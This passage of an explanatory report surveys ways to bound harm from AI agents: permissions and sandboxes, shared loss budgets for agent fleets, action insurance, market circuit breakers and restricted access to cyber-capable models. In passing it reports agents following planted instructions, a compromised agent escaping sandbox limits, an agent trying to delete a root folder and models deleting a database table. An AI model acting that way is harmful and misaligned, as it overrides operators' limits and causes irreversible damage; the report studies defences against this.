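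Removing a permission blocks every route that needs it, but this helps only if the operator knows which routes those are. An agent without an email tool can still send messages if it can run its own programs on a computer with an internet connection. Developers therefore combine permission limits with sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to isolate both the file system and the network, because a compromised agent could use either one to escape the limits on the other. OpenAI's coding agent has no network access by default and can change files only in its current workspace.

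### Harm that narrow permissions leave possible

Restricting an agent's permissions also doesn't prevent harm from the permissions it still has. In the test by Iyer and Suresh Babu, reading an email counts as confirming the recipient of the reply, on the assumption that the address comes from verified data. The agent can then see the tool for sending email, but the system doesn't check which address the agent enters. Iyer and Suresh Babu say their system doesn't prevent wrong arguments, any misuse of a tool after authorisation, or mistakes in the risk labels. Rules like Progent's would prevent some of these errors because they can restrict the recipient to one address, but the agent could still send that person something false.

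Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent reads salary records and saves its reports in a shared folder, and another reads the folder and emails suppliers. Neither alone can send salaries to a supplier, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) suggests looking for such combinations before the agents run. Its method connects two agents on a diagram if their combined reach exceeds a threshold set by the company and either they can message each other or one can write something the other can read. The company then examines what each connected group could do together, including whether one agent could approve another's access to something it can't open itself.

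The diagram shows what the permissions allow, and Parisel notes that a connection isn't evidence that information actually flows. He hasn't tested the method in experiments. In a large company where most agents share folders, it might connect so many agents that nobody could check every group, though a higher threshold would connect fewer.

People can undo a narrow limit by approving whatever the agent asks for. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But a person who approves nearly everything out of habit would also approve most of an attacker's requests, and Progent's guarantee would provide little protection if that person were the approver. Asking less often should help people pay attention, so it is encouraging that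 only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

### The limits developers set in practice

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents for users, and asked each of them how their team had tried to reduce one particular risk. Several of the limits they described are generic:

| Limit | Developers who described it, out of 35 |
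|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Control over which data and tools the agent may use | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| A person who confirms or revises actions | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Automatic stop after too much time or too many attempts | 3 |

Because the interviews were open-ended, a developer who didn't mention a limit may still use it. The table is therefore better evidence of which kinds of limits developers use than of how common each one is.

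Some of these limits are close to least privilege. One developer's agent could read a confidential sales database and use Google Search, so the team made sure it never called the two together. Some teams tried to make every action reversible, although others pointed out that some actions can't be reversed. A company's security team had flagged an agent that was trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

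Twelve developers said that protective measures made their agents perform worse. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work, which continues after release because somebody has to maintain the limits. Ten mentioned competing business priorities and nine mentioned time pressure. In the benchmarks, agents with well-designed limits completed nearly as many tasks as agents without them, but the benchmarks don't measure most of these problems. Benchmark tasks are also fixed, so designers can work out in advance which tools each one needs, whereas a product's customers keep asking for new things.

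The developers were also unsure whether their limits worked. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. One said that adding such a control meant "introducing another point of failure". Others had written the limits into the agent's instructions, and eight worried that agents could break such rules.

All 35 developers worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already dealt with the risks of agents. Developers elsewhere may well set fewer limits than these did.

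## Simulations of many agents that each obey their limits

A company's fleet of agents can lose more than the company can afford without any agent exceeding its limit, as with the 500 agents that could each spend €2,000 a day. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates such a company and tests a remedy.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

In the simulation, 50 purchasing agents each handle one product line. Each agent can spend at most $50,000 per order, and a rate limit caps how often it orders. The company's owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure (money the company won't get back) over a trading day. Then a supplier's prices jump, all 50 agents receive an alert, and it makes sense for each of them to buy immediately.

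The day lasts 1,000 time steps, or ticks. On an ordinary tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. For 50 ticks after the alert, the chance is 5%. This produces about 125 orders in those 50 ticks and 24 in the rest of the day. A typical order costs $15,000, and the company recovers three quarters of the money on average, so it loses $3,750 per order. The company loses about $560,000 on all 149 orders.

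Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its $250,000 tolerance in every run and lost about $600,000 on average, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With 10 agents, losses stayed within the tolerance. They reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or $12 million, with 1,000 agents.

The company could have seen the danger in advance by multiplying each agent's limit by the number of agents, as the retailer did for its refund agents. If each of the 50 agents places one order for $50,000, the company spends $2.5 million, ten times what its owner is prepared to lose. The separate limits cap the total, but that cap rises with every agent the company adds, while the owner's tolerance for loss stays the same.

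The simulated circuit breaker, which stopped all ordering when the observed loss reached $250,000, worked well only if losses were observed immediately. In that case, the company's losses ended at 1.03 times its tolerance, slightly over because a loss registers only after the order has gone through. When losses took 50 ticks to show up, they ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker, because the alert itself lasted only 50 ticks. In a real company the delay could be weeks, for example if a supplier takes that long to refuse a return.

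### One account for the whole fleet

The proposed remedy is a shared account, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call an irreversibility budget. Software between the agents and the outside world checks every order against this account before placing it.

The software first calculates a charge for the loss that would remain after the company recovered what it could. In the simulation, the company loses at most 52% of an order's price in 95 cases out of 100, so the charge is 52% of the price, or $7,800 for a typical order. The charge depends on the type of action, and should be very low for a draft order that the company can cancel and high for a signed long-term contract.

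The software then reserves the charge in the shared account. The agent and its workflow (the larger job it belongs to) can also have their own accounts, and the charge has to fit in all of them. The software checks the balances and reserves the charge in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the last $8,000. If someone cancels the order, the software is supposed to release the reservation.

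If any of the accounts lacks room, the software refuses the order or refers it to a person. A $250,000 account with nothing reserved has room for 32 typical orders, which reserve $249,600 in total. Together they lose about $120,000 on average, because most orders lose much less than 52%. This matches the simulation, where losses settled near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size. With 50 agents, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, which puts the chance of a run exceeding it at no more than about 1.3%.

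The owner could instead give each agent a fixed $5,000 share of the $250,000, but that is too little for a typical order. A shared account lets busy agents use money that idle agents don't need.

Splitting a large order into small ones also gains nothing under the shared account. In one test, attackers controlled several agents and tried to move $1.5 million in amounts small enough to pass each agent's cap. The separate limits let all of it through. The shared account let through $459,000, however finely the attackers split the sum, because the charge depends only on the amount spent. When each agent could use no more than 5% of the account, the attackers moved $200,000.

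### The work it refuses

With a budget equal to the tolerance, the account let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders the alert triggered. The greater harm came after the alert had used up the day's budget, when the software refused ordinary orders too until the next day's budget arrived. An attacker who can't steal much could still stop everyone else's work by using up the budget.

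The owner can choose a different budget. Halving it still let through 93% of routine orders. Doubling it to $500,000 left more room during the alert, but up to a third of runs then exceeded the tolerance.

Other rules recovered much of the lost work. When one workflow misbehaved, limiting it to 60% of the account raised the share of another workflow's orders that went through from 48% to 89%. Letting staff approve up to 50 extra orders a day restored 93% of the work after the alert but added $75,000 of exposure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't count that money as overspending, because a person chose to accept the risk. This is reasonable for accounting, but the company can still lose the money.

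The account also limits only one period at a time. Attackers who spread their transfers over three periods took out 72% of the money, because the budget refilled each period. A budget over a longer period would limit a slow theft better, but if it ran out in one morning, work could be blocked for weeks.

### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler separate two guarantees. The first is that the declared charges never add up to more than the budget. This holds if the software can identify which agent is acting, keeps one consistent balance, never processes the same reservation twice, and takes its charges from a trusted source rather than from the agents. The second is that the company's real losses stay within its tolerance, which also requires the charges to be high enough to cover those losses, including when many orders go wrong together.

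They tested the second guarantee by making the charges wrong in several ways:

| What was wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Every charge was half what it should have been | 32% |
| Attackers' final transfers carried the label "refundable" | 77% |
| The alert also cut average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with higher charges from 5 ticks after the alert began | 39% |

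When recovery is poor, the account charges $7,800 for a typical order that loses $11,250 on average, so it still shows a safe balance while the company overspends. This could easily happen, because if 50 agents buy the same goods in a panic, the company may find few buyers for the surplus.

Raising the charges helps only if it happens almost immediately. Raising them after a delay of 10 ticks made no difference. During the alert the agents propose 2.5 orders per tick, which would fill an empty account in about 13 ticks, and routine orders have usually filled part of it already.

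When charges were set at four times the correct level, the company could carry out only 5% of the purchases its agents proposed. A manager would notice that quickly, whereas nobody notices a charge that is too low until the losses arrive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

The design identifies an action from the tool and the request it sends, rather than from the agent's label for it, so that attackers can't choose their own labels. The test with refundable labels shows what happens if that identification fails.

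### Whether agents really act together

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents do the same thing. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, the task largely determined which outside action an agent took. In AgentDojo, agents doing different jobs encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them carried out the same outside action.

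These records are good evidence that agents in the same situation behave alike. They don't show how often a company's agents face the same situation at the same time, because the benchmarks' designers deliberately gave many agents the same task or the same planted text.

Language models, however, herded less than finance professionals in a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, which Nagaraj and Lee cite in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The study repeated with language models a herding experiment that others had run with the professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But the experiment measures whether traders copy one another. The purchasing agents would all buy without copying anyone, because each has received the same alert.

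Market simulations also suggest that shared information is the main problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced simple trading programs with language models and found that prices moved closer to their true value as more models took part, but not when the models shared an information source. If that source was misleading, the market could become less stable than one with only random traders. The more capable models also behaved more alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market result in which ten model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

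### Pricing and insuring what agents do

A fleet's owner needs a price for each action, and two other proposals from 2026 address how to set one. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) compares each action with a safe default, which is a milder action fixed in advance by contract. The default for a large payment is a draft that waits for approval, and the default for deleting a database table is a log entry describing the proposed deletion. The price is a cautious estimate of how much more the company could lose by going ahead than by taking the default. If the price fits in the remaining budget, the software permits that one action. Otherwise it carries out the default or asks a person.

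Chen tested this with three language models on a real database. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs. Deleting a table, which is irreversible, used about 6,400 units, so with a budget of 6,500 only the model's own choice could prevent it. Two OpenAI models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

Chen's guarantee is that total losses will stay below the total of the prices charged with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. It assumes that the chances of each price being too low add up to no more than 5%. Split equally over a run of 100 actions, that allows each price a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. To confirm that from experience, a company would need to watch about 6,000 comparable actions without finding a single price too low.

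In the companion theory paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen adds that one common statistical method for setting such prices assumes new cases resemble old ones. An agent that adapts its choices to the prices breaks this assumption. Chen also doesn't claim that the budget leads to better outcomes, since an agent whose budget doesn't cover an action may have no safer way to do the job.

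Order-splitting was a problem here too, because Chen's first version didn't charge small payments against the agent's budget of 500 units. An agent could hand out ten $50 coupons without using any of the budget, although a single $500 refund would have needed 675 units, more than the budget allowed. Chen's fix adds up the payments to one customer over a period and calculates the charge for the total before the first coupon goes out. It doesn't combine payments to different customers, so a fleet of agents could still overspend unless its owner also kept a shared account like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's.

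Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer cover an agent's whole run on a task. The premium would depend on the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did, because overwriting a file does little harm on a test system and a great deal in a bank's accounts. In their tests, accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged, since a premium only changes who pays. Losses fell when the record also triggered a review or another check before a risky action. Over 1,000 recorded coding runs, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72% when the system intervened in 18.8% of runs. They calculated these losses with their own rules, based partly on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a history of settled claims for agents.

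Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough past runs, a premium based on the record is more accurate than a single price for everyone who uses the product. The proof assumes independent runs by an agent with a defined role, meaning one kind of task and limited permissions. The number of runs needed rises with the fourth power of the largest possible claim, so doubling that claim requires about 16 times as many runs if nothing else changes. Rare, very large losses are therefore the hardest to price. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely or set their own goals, and say insurers should wait for narrower roles or explicit caps. A fault that hits every customer at once doesn't average out across policies, for the same reason as in Nagaraj and Lee's floor for a shared model.

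An insurance contract caps only the insurer's loss, by setting a maximum payout, and the customer bears anything above it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes building compensation into each payment that an agent handles. This would make harm more reversible where money can repair it.

### Chosen numbers and missing prices

How far the fleet exceeded its owner's tolerance depended on the numbers that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose. If the alert lasted 10 ticks instead of 50, the agents would place about 50 orders in the day and lose roughly $200,000 on average, which is within the tolerance. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of language models in finance, considers such simulations better suited to generating hypotheses, and finds no studies of how many such agents affect a market at scale.

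Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also acknowledge that their safety results are optimistic, because they constructed the charges instead of learning them from experience. The results on refused work are pessimistic, because the simulation never returns reserved money to the account after a refund.

They simulated only money lost on purchases, but actions that are each permitted can also combine to cause other harms. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent broke a rule about consent in 22 of 60 runs through actions that were each allowed. In another kind of failure, two runs each obeyed the rules but together broke them. Nine language models approved nearly every action when they saw it alone, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest charging separately for harms that money can't measure, such as data loss, but didn't test this.

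Like the other generic limits, the $7,800 charge applies whatever led the agent to place the order, but someone has to know how large a loss the order could cause. If an agent orders $15,000 of an ordinary solvent and the warehouse stores it next to a chemical it reacts with, a fire could destroy the building, yet the software would charge only $7,800. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design charges an action it can't identify at the rate of the most expensive class it might belong to. That is a sensible default, but it wouldn't apply here because the software could easily identify an order for solvent.

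## What financial markets show about rate limits and circuit breakers

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose how often their simulated agents ordered and how much each order lost, whereas stock markets provide data on real trades and losses. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A year later the US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a steep fall, whatever its cause.

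### Limits on the market, on one stock and on one broker

The current market-wide rules use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and compare it with its level at the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives three thresholds:

| Fall since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
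| 13% | The same |
| 20% | The market closes for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

Exchanges arrived at these figures by trial and error. In 1988 they set the lower threshold at 250 points on the Dow, then a 12% fall. The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, after a 350-point fall. The Dow had nearly quadrupled since 1988, so that fall was only 4.54%. Thresholds set in points had become much tighter because the market had grown. The Dow had already fallen by at least that percentage on 11 days since 1945, and staff at the stock market regulator concluded that the thresholds should be much higher. Exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%, 20% and 30%, and lowered them after a crash in 2010.

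Price bands do a similar job for individual stocks. According to *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, the bands sit a set percentage above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, 5% for most large companies. Nobody can trade outside the bands, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

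The third kind of limit applies before an order reaches an exchange. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct market access. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, these brokers must have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. This is the nearest equivalent to the bank-enforced limit on the purchasing agent's card.

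### A five-second pause

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records of every trade to reconstruct what followed.

The fund's selling program had a kind of rate limit. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. But trading per minute during the crash was nearly eight times as heavy as earlier in the day, so 9% came to many more contracts just when buyers were scarce. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price of the E-mini fell 5.1%. A limit set as a share of overall activity loosens as activity rises, and a fleet of agents whose quota depended on the fleet's total traffic would have the same problem.

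By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), of CME, told a US Senate committee that the market reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes. That is a gain of 3.8%.

The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped by giving buyers a moment to place orders while nobody could sell. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses for this reason. But with only one event, we can't rule out that buyers were about to return anyway, and a pause this short may suit only crashes that weren't caused by news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought five seconds might be too short if a major event had moved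 prices.

The pause covered only futures. While the E-mini recovered, some individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices, and a few shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled only these trades, so an investor who had sold at half price could not undo the sale.

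The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip during the May 2010 flash crash. The Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold, and under the rules of the time even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. The reforms that followed introduced price bands on single stocks and lowered the market-wide thresholds.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012 the broker Knight Capital incorrectly installed new software in its order system, which still contained a defective function that nobody was meant to use. On 1 August some customers' orders triggered the function, which couldn't recognise when an order had been filled and kept sending more. The SEC found that the system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

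A cap on Knight's holdings would have worked without a list of hazards, which would probably have missed the leftover function in the order system. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, Knight's unwanted position was about $3.5 billion of shares bought in 80 companies and $3.15 billion sold short (shares it owed but didn't own) in 74 others. The total, $6.65 billion, built up at an average of about $148 million a minute. If the build-up was steady, a $300 million cap on that total would have stopped the trading after about two minutes, and if losses were proportional to the position, Knight would have lost about $21 million.

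The result depends heavily on what the cap measures. Many firms watch their net position, which is purchases minus short sales, because gains on one side tend to offset losses on the other. Knight's net position at the end was $350 million, so a $300 million cap on that figure would have let the fault run for about 39 minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not help because it responds to the index, not to one broker's losses.

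Rule 15c3-5 had already been in force for a year, but the SEC concluded that Knight's controls didn't meet it, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. WilmerHale also concludes that a firm needs controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A required limit doesn't stop anything unless it is enforced, as with the unenforced limits that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own software.

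### When the halts themselves spread

The limits on single stocks caused their own problems on 24 August 2015. Before the market opened at 9:30, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was more than 5% below its previous close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen to its 5% overnight limit and could not trade lower.

Exchange-traded funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price near the value of its basket, but on August 24 nearly half of the underlying securities didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, and the prices of many funds plunged. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three per product.

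Some halts came from a badly chosen reference price. If a security had no trades in its opening auction, the exchange used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. Suppose a fund's basket is worth $50, but the best offer to buy is $30 and the best offer to sell is $50, so the reference price is $40. With a band of 10% either side, nobody can trade above $44, and trading halts when the price starts to return to $50. The exchanges found, in an analysis the SEC cites, that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade, and they changed the rule in July 2016.

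Economists at the SEC found that 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds (19.2%) had price moves large enough to trigger a trading pause. A fund's size, usual trading volume and price volatility didn't appear to predict whether it would be paused. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, because the S&P 500 fell less than 6%.

### Four halts in ten days

The 7% halt had never happened until March 2020, when investors took fright at the COVID-19 pandemic. It then happened four times:

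| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each halt promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, but some options and futures still traded after the halts began. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 such trades. CME stopped its futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those minutes, and CME cancelled none of them.

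The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group consisted of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its own rules. It also could not observe the same mornings without a halt.

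The WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, reached a similar view from detailed trading data. It found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that prices reflected information better. Investment Executive reports that the same research also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices afterwards, which makes trading more expensive.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* partly supplies the missing comparison. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in affected stocks with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Price swings and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The halts seem to have made the first minutes of trading more volatile but also brought buyers back.

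### Rushing to sell before a halt

Suppose an investor needs to raise cash today, the index is down 6%, and trading stops at 7%. She might have waited until the afternoon for a better price, but the market could be closed by then, so she sells at once. If enough investors do the same, their sales push the loss to 7%, and the threshold itself has caused the drop that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

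Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a halt may bring their trades forward, which makes the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, using a model in which prices swing more as they approach the threshold. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models in which traders have different information, such as one by Greenwald and Stein from 1991, are more favourable to halts.

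In the two clearest cases, a second threshold closed the market for the day. In October 1997, US trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the second breaker and ended the session. Officials and traders later thought the two thresholds were too close together, and that the prospect of early closure may have added to the selling.

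China adopted a similar design at the start of 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it closed about half an hour after opening. The authorities then suspended the system. A committee advising the SEC later cited evidence that selling had intensified as losses neared 7%, because people were trying to trade before the market closed. The economic news that week was also bad, so the rule did not cause all of the selling.

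American evidence from 2020 on the magnet effect is mixed. The Golub Center observed that prices fell fast and seemed to accelerate towards the 7% threshold, but the WFE found that traders tended to hold back just before a halt rather than rush to trade. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because the market kept falling past 7% after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

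That last argument is weak, because a magnet effect concerns what happens before the halt, and the 7% rule cannot trip again the same day. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, which leaves almost no trading before the halt to study. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07%, less than a percentage point short of a halt, and then turned back. The group says it has no data on what happens near 20%, the only remaining threshold that ends trading for the day.

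The effect of price bands is also hard to isolate. An analysis by the consulting firm Cornerstone, discussed by the SEC, found that trading conditions worsened about as much around single-stock halts as around other large price moves. The data couldn't show whether conditions would have worsened without the bands or worsened because traders saw a halt coming.

It seems that a short halt does little to draw traders in when the next threshold is far away, but a threshold that locks them out for the day can draw them in if it is close to the first. The evidence for the second claim comes from only two markets in three days of trading.

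### Loss in a day and loss in total

The market fell 8.8% over the week that ended on 13 March 2020 and 12% on the following Monday, a loss of almost 20% in six trading days despite three halts. The rule measures each day's fall from the previous day's close, so no single day reached even the 13% threshold.

Even the closure at 20% caps only a single day's loss, and only roughly, because the index updates once a second and can jump past a threshold between readings. Three consecutive days of 20% falls would nearly halve the market (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), even if the breaker worked perfectly each time.

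Price bands have a moving reference too. A stock can fall 5%, pause, reopen at the lower price and fall another 5%. Ten such falls can happen in about an hour and leave the stock down 40%. A halt also doesn't protect existing shareholders, who can't sell if the company's prospects worsen while trading is stopped.

These limits slow the loss and give people time to act, but how much that helps depends on what people do with the time. In the inequality for the refund agents, a limit on loss per hour caps total loss only if something also limits the number of hours. A market breaker that restarts on a timer doesn't do that. Knight's fault, for example, would still have been there after a 15-minute halt.

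A cap on the total does not loosen with time. If Knight had been unable to hold more than $300 million of shares until a person raised the limit, neither waiting nor a new trading day would have given the faulty system more room. The drawback is that a budget that runs out early also stops legitimate work, as happened in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation.

### Request, token, step and spending limits

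Companies that sell access to AI models already use rate limits. Request limits cap how many times a minute a customer's software can call the model, and token limits cap how much text the model reads and writes in that minute, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI and Anthropic publish both limits for business customers and generally raise them as a customer spends more. The limits are mainly meant to share out computing capacity and keep one customer from slowing the service for others.

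A spending limit caps the customer's bill, often for a month. A step limit is usually part of the agent's software and stops a run after a set number of actions.

The provider's servers enforce request, token and spending limits outside the model, so these limits hold whatever goes wrong with the model. But they measure text and computing costs, and harm isn't proportional to either.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent uses one cent's worth of computing to read a case and order a refund. A $100 monthly limit on the retailer's AI bill still allows 10,000 refunds a month, or $5 million at $500 each. The spending limit bounds only the AI bill, so the payment system has to bound the refunds. A token limit may even stop a careful agent before a careless one, because checking the receipt, the order history and the returned parcel uses far more tokens than simply paying.

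A per-account limit doesn't hold a fraudster with 50 accounts to one account's usage unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person. A customer might also believe that a monthly budget stops spending when it only triggers an email.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If the purchasing agent cancels the laboratory's weekly coolant delivery to order from a cheaper supplier, then reaches its step limit before placing the new order, the freezer will run out of coolant even though the limit worked as intended. Exchanges deal with a related problem by letting investors cancel or queue orders during a halt. An agent's operator could check before such a job starts that enough steps remain to finish it, or make the agent place the new order before it cancels the old one.

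### Conditions that carry over to AI

Market limits depend on facts about markets that may not hold for an AI agent. The refund agents' two channels, payments and email, show how much this can vary within one company:

| Condition | US shares | Refund payments | Customer records sent by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activity passes one point | Nearly all, because the exchanges halt together | Yes, if the agents can pay only through the payment system | Only if the retailer has closed every other way out |
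| Someone can measure the trouble quickly | Yes, the index updates every second | The amount paid at once, but which refunds were wrong perhaps weeks later | The number of messages, but not the harm to the customers |
| People can undo it | Some trades, under fixed rules | Sometimes, if the money is still within reach | No |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can slow or stop every customer at once, much as an exchange can halt trading. Nobody can do this for a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Even with a hosted model, an agent limited on one service can act through another, just as a limit on futures in the 2010 flash crash left shares unprotected.

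Finding an equivalent of a market price is harder. The S&P 500 gives a circuit breaker a single number that everybody accepts and that is available a second after the event. An operator of refund agents can similarly monitor total payments and halt everything when they reach three times the usual amount. That measure would catch a burst of wrong refunds but miss a slow trickle. The simulated breaker for agent fleets failed in much the same way when losses took time to appear.

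Another difference is that when share prices crash for no good reason, other investors can make money by buying, and a pause gives them time to do it. Nobody profits from correcting a wrong refund to a fraudster who has already moved the money. A market can reopen by itself, but an agent that has gone wrong will probably still be wrong when a timer runs out, so its breaker should stay tripped until a person has looked at what happened.

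Operators may be better able than exchanges to reduce the magnet effect. Exchanges make their thresholds public because traders must know the rules of the market, but a retailer doesn't have to tell its agents how much of the day's allowance remains. Hiding the limit removes one reason for an agent to hurry as it approaches. However, an agent that doesn't know it is about to stop can't choose a safe place to do so, and might leave the laboratory without coolant. An agent may also infer the limit from refused requests. There is much less evidence on how agents behave near a limit than on how traders do, and most of the evaluations that Bouke audited don't even record whether the agent knew its limit.

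## What restricted access to AI models has bounded in practice

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can choose its customers as well as slow them down. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their programmes provide much of the evidence on what such restrictions achieve.

Restricting access affects three groups in different ways. Approved users are the people and organisations the developer lets in. Misusers want to do harm with the model, and sometimes include approved users. Third parties never use the model but depend on systems that others use it on.

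| Group | What restricting access does |
|---|---|
| Approved users | Sets a ceiling on their number, which the developer can raise |
| Misusers | Delays them, and costs extra effort for those who don't wait |
| Third parties | Sets no ceiling on how many the harm could reach |

### Forms of restriction

The other forms of restriction depend on closed weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. While the weights stay on its servers, the developer can turn customers away, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy that gets out.

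In the Frontier Model Forum's example of a staged release, a model goes first to a small group under strict monitoring, then to verified commercial customers, then to researchers, and then to the public. The first group may be too small to reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions and 50 organisations run 100 sessions each, the chance that any of them sees it is about 5%.

Identity checks tie each account to a real person or organisation. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security professionals also requires legal attestations and restricts what people may use the models for. SecurityBrief UK reports that individual accounts will need hardware security keys to log in. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI accepts connections to its riskiest tools only from approved network addresses. These checks establish who a user is, but a disgruntled employee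 would pass all of them.

Trusted-user programmes give approved people more access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general-purpose model without the software that normally screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research.

Anthropic has three access tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user is authorised to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like.

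A developer can also sell the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with its Fable and Mythos models.

### How quickly the circle widened

The Mythos models are Anthropic's strongest for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first programme for them on 7 April 2026, and the company has since let in more users several times:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos model |
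|---|---|
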